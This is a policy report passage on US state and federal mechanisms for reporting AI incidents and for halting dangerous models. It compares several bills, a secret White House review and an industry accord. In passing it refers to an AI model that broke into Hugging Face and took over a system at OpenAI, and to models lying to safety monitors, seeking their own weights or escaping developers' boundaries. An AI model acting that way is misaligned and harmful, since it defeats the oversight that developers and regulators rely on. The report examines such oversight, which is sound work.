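Outsiders can sometimes report what a developer has missed. According to the California Legislature's summary of the law, California must set up a reporting channel for the public as well as developers, and IRMI, an insurance research publisher, describes a similar one in New York. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in mid-July, although it did not know whose model had attacked it. No single company can make all its suppliers and competitors check their records, but a state office with Hugging Face's report could have asked every large developer to search its logs for Hugging Face's credentials. The office might have found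 the link to OpenAI before OpenAI came across it while cleaning up.

### A secret federal review

The US government first tried a voluntary approach. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a voluntary pre-release review of "covered frontier models" and set up classified benchmarks of hacking ability to decide which models count. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) describes how the review then took shape through talks with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, while the dispute over Fable 5 was still recent.

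The White House completed the framework by early August and kept it secret. It showed companies the final document at a meeting but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they have had to work from memory, Mills reported. Her sources could not say who would examine the models or how a company should approach the government, and they weren't sure which models the framework covered. One said the definition in effect left companies to recognize a new frontier model when they made one.

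The framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before a model's release, so it would have done little about the Hugging Face breach even if it had been in place in June. It encourages companies to share a model close to its release date, when the model may already have been running inside the company for months. The framework leaves out open-weight models, according to Coleman, although nobody can withdraw those after release.

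A second voluntary agreement followed on 29 September. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

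The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to appoint a safety team and an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who can read internal alerts might notice that the company handled one badly, but under the accord the auditor reports this to the company's own board. The accord states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

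### The powers before Congress

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee in the House of Representatives and none had reached a vote of the full House. Three broader proposals lead the debate on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

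Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets out an emergency power in the most detail. Under the version introduced in July, which Trahan has since revised, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step if there was no time. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day.

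That version would also have required the largest developers to hire licensed outside verifiers, who could inspect their records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. This would have partly addressed late discovery, because the verifier would not have had to wait for the company to conclude that something was wrong.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government would not need to rush to stop a bad one. This requirement alone would not have stopped OpenAI's test, however, because the company was using the models internally.

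The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until September 2028. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model but would still have to learn from companies, or by chance, that it needed to be stopped.

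Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. The draft would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What has to happen first | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (July version) | Commerce Secretary | A preliminary finding, with a hearing available afterwards | Yes |
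| MONITOR | Commerce regulator | Nothing, since a release needs approval | Approval applies to releases |
| SAFE AI | Commerce Secretary | A judgment that the danger is serious and immediate | Yes, through tests before internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | Consultation with Commerce and the intelligence director | Aimed at developers' most powerful systems |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk | Not known |

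Two smaller bills address narrower gaps. One, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give companies seven days from discovery to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department, and give Commerce 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious threats, according to PYMNTS. Its deadline for companies has the same weakness as those in the state laws. A company that discovered an incident on 20 July would have had until 27 July to report it.

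The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its role, would require the largest developers to keep a working way to slow down or shut off their models. A company without one could be fined up to $2 million a day, and a company that defied an order up to $20 million, according to *Policy Pulse*. Signs that could trigger an order include a model lying to safety monitors or trying to access its own weights without permission. Officials would see few of these signs themselves, so this power too depends on someone inside the company reporting them.

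### Too many reports, and too few readers

A broad duty to report could overwhelm the office that receives the reports. If companies had been required to report each of the tens of thousands of incidents under investigation in September, the office could easily have missed a serious one. NIST's backlog of software flaws shows how a public office can fall behind when it receives more submissions than its staff can handle.

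California avoided this by counting only deaths, injuries and catastrophes, but that leaves out near misses that could be early signs of something worse. A better filter would be whether a model got past a boundary its developer meant to hold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes close, since it counts loss of control as an incident even if no one is hurt. OpenAI's proposal is narrower because it counts only harm to other companies. It would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face but might not have covered the takeover of OpenAI's own system five days earlier, depending on how officials read the word "could".

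Secrecy is a harder problem. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so residents can't check whether the state acted on a report, and other developers may repeat a mistake they never heard about. The state may pass a report to the legislature, the governor or federal officials, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but agencies must first consider trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity.

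There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A public account of how a model escaped could help an attacker use the same route before anyone closes it, and companies will write more frankly if a rival's lawyers can't read the reports. But these reasons weaken with time. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure handles the same conflict with a deadline, and a state could do the same for AI incidents by publishing the technical lessons after, say, 90 days, with trade secrets removed. None of the three reporting regimes sets such a deadline for publishing individual reports.

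### Guarding against a bad order

The withdrawal of Fable 5, which was ordered without technical evidence or an end date, shows the risk of emergency powers. A wider power could be used to punish a critic or favour a competitor.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act addresses several of these complaints. An order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. The company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The bill would also stop federal officials from using any other law to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use export controls if they cited a different reason, such as foreign military intelligence.

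The stated conditions and the hearing would have helped Anthropic more than the time limits. Commerce lifted all its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, and Anthropic spent that time working out what would satisfy officials. A provisional order could have lasted 45 days.

Anthropic's draft protects companies better by bringing in a judge before the model goes offline. But this causes delay, and the government may be unable to prove its case without records that only the company has. In the invented figures used earlier for Fable 5, a shutdown costs $20 million a day and a serious flaw left online costs $100 million a day. With those figures, acting first is worthwhile whenever the chance that the flaw is serious exceeds 20%. Waiting three days for a court would have an expected net cost of $30 million if that chance were 30%, but would save an expected $30 million if it were 10%. A rule that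 lets officials act at once but gives a judge the case within days would limit the losses from both needless shutdowns and serious flaws left online, provided that the court and the agency can find people who understand the evidence.

### Who would judge the evidence?

Most of the federal work would fall to CAISI or a similar new office. CAISI already tests models for hacking ability, but its leadership has been unstable. Chris Fall resigned as director on 20 July 2026, the day before OpenAI's admission. He was the third director to leave in six months, by *Policy Pulse*'s count. One predecessor, Collin Burns, lasted less than a week in April. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, NIST, took over as acting director. The White House had also left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, an initiative it launched on 14 July to coordinate AI safety work.

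How well a testing requirement works depends on the people who do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argues that a rule requiring assessment before release would bind companies "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". If CAISI's staff can't keep up, either unsafe models will pass or safe ones will be delayed. Companies would blame the government for the delays, and officials would be under pressure to approve models without proper testing.

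The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would rely on independent organisations for much of the assessment, so the government would need to hire fewer specialists. But a verifier paid by a developer has a reason to keep its client happy. To address this, the July FRONTIER text called for Congress's auditors to report every year on how independent the verifiers were. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers, and that with so few, government testers could be faster and more independent.

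The number of staff needed is modest. Keeping one qualified official on duty day and night for each of five developers would take 840 hours a week, or about 21 people working 40 hours each. Covering holidays and sickness and providing a second opinion might double that. Hiring these people would be difficult because they could earn far more at the companies they would be watching.
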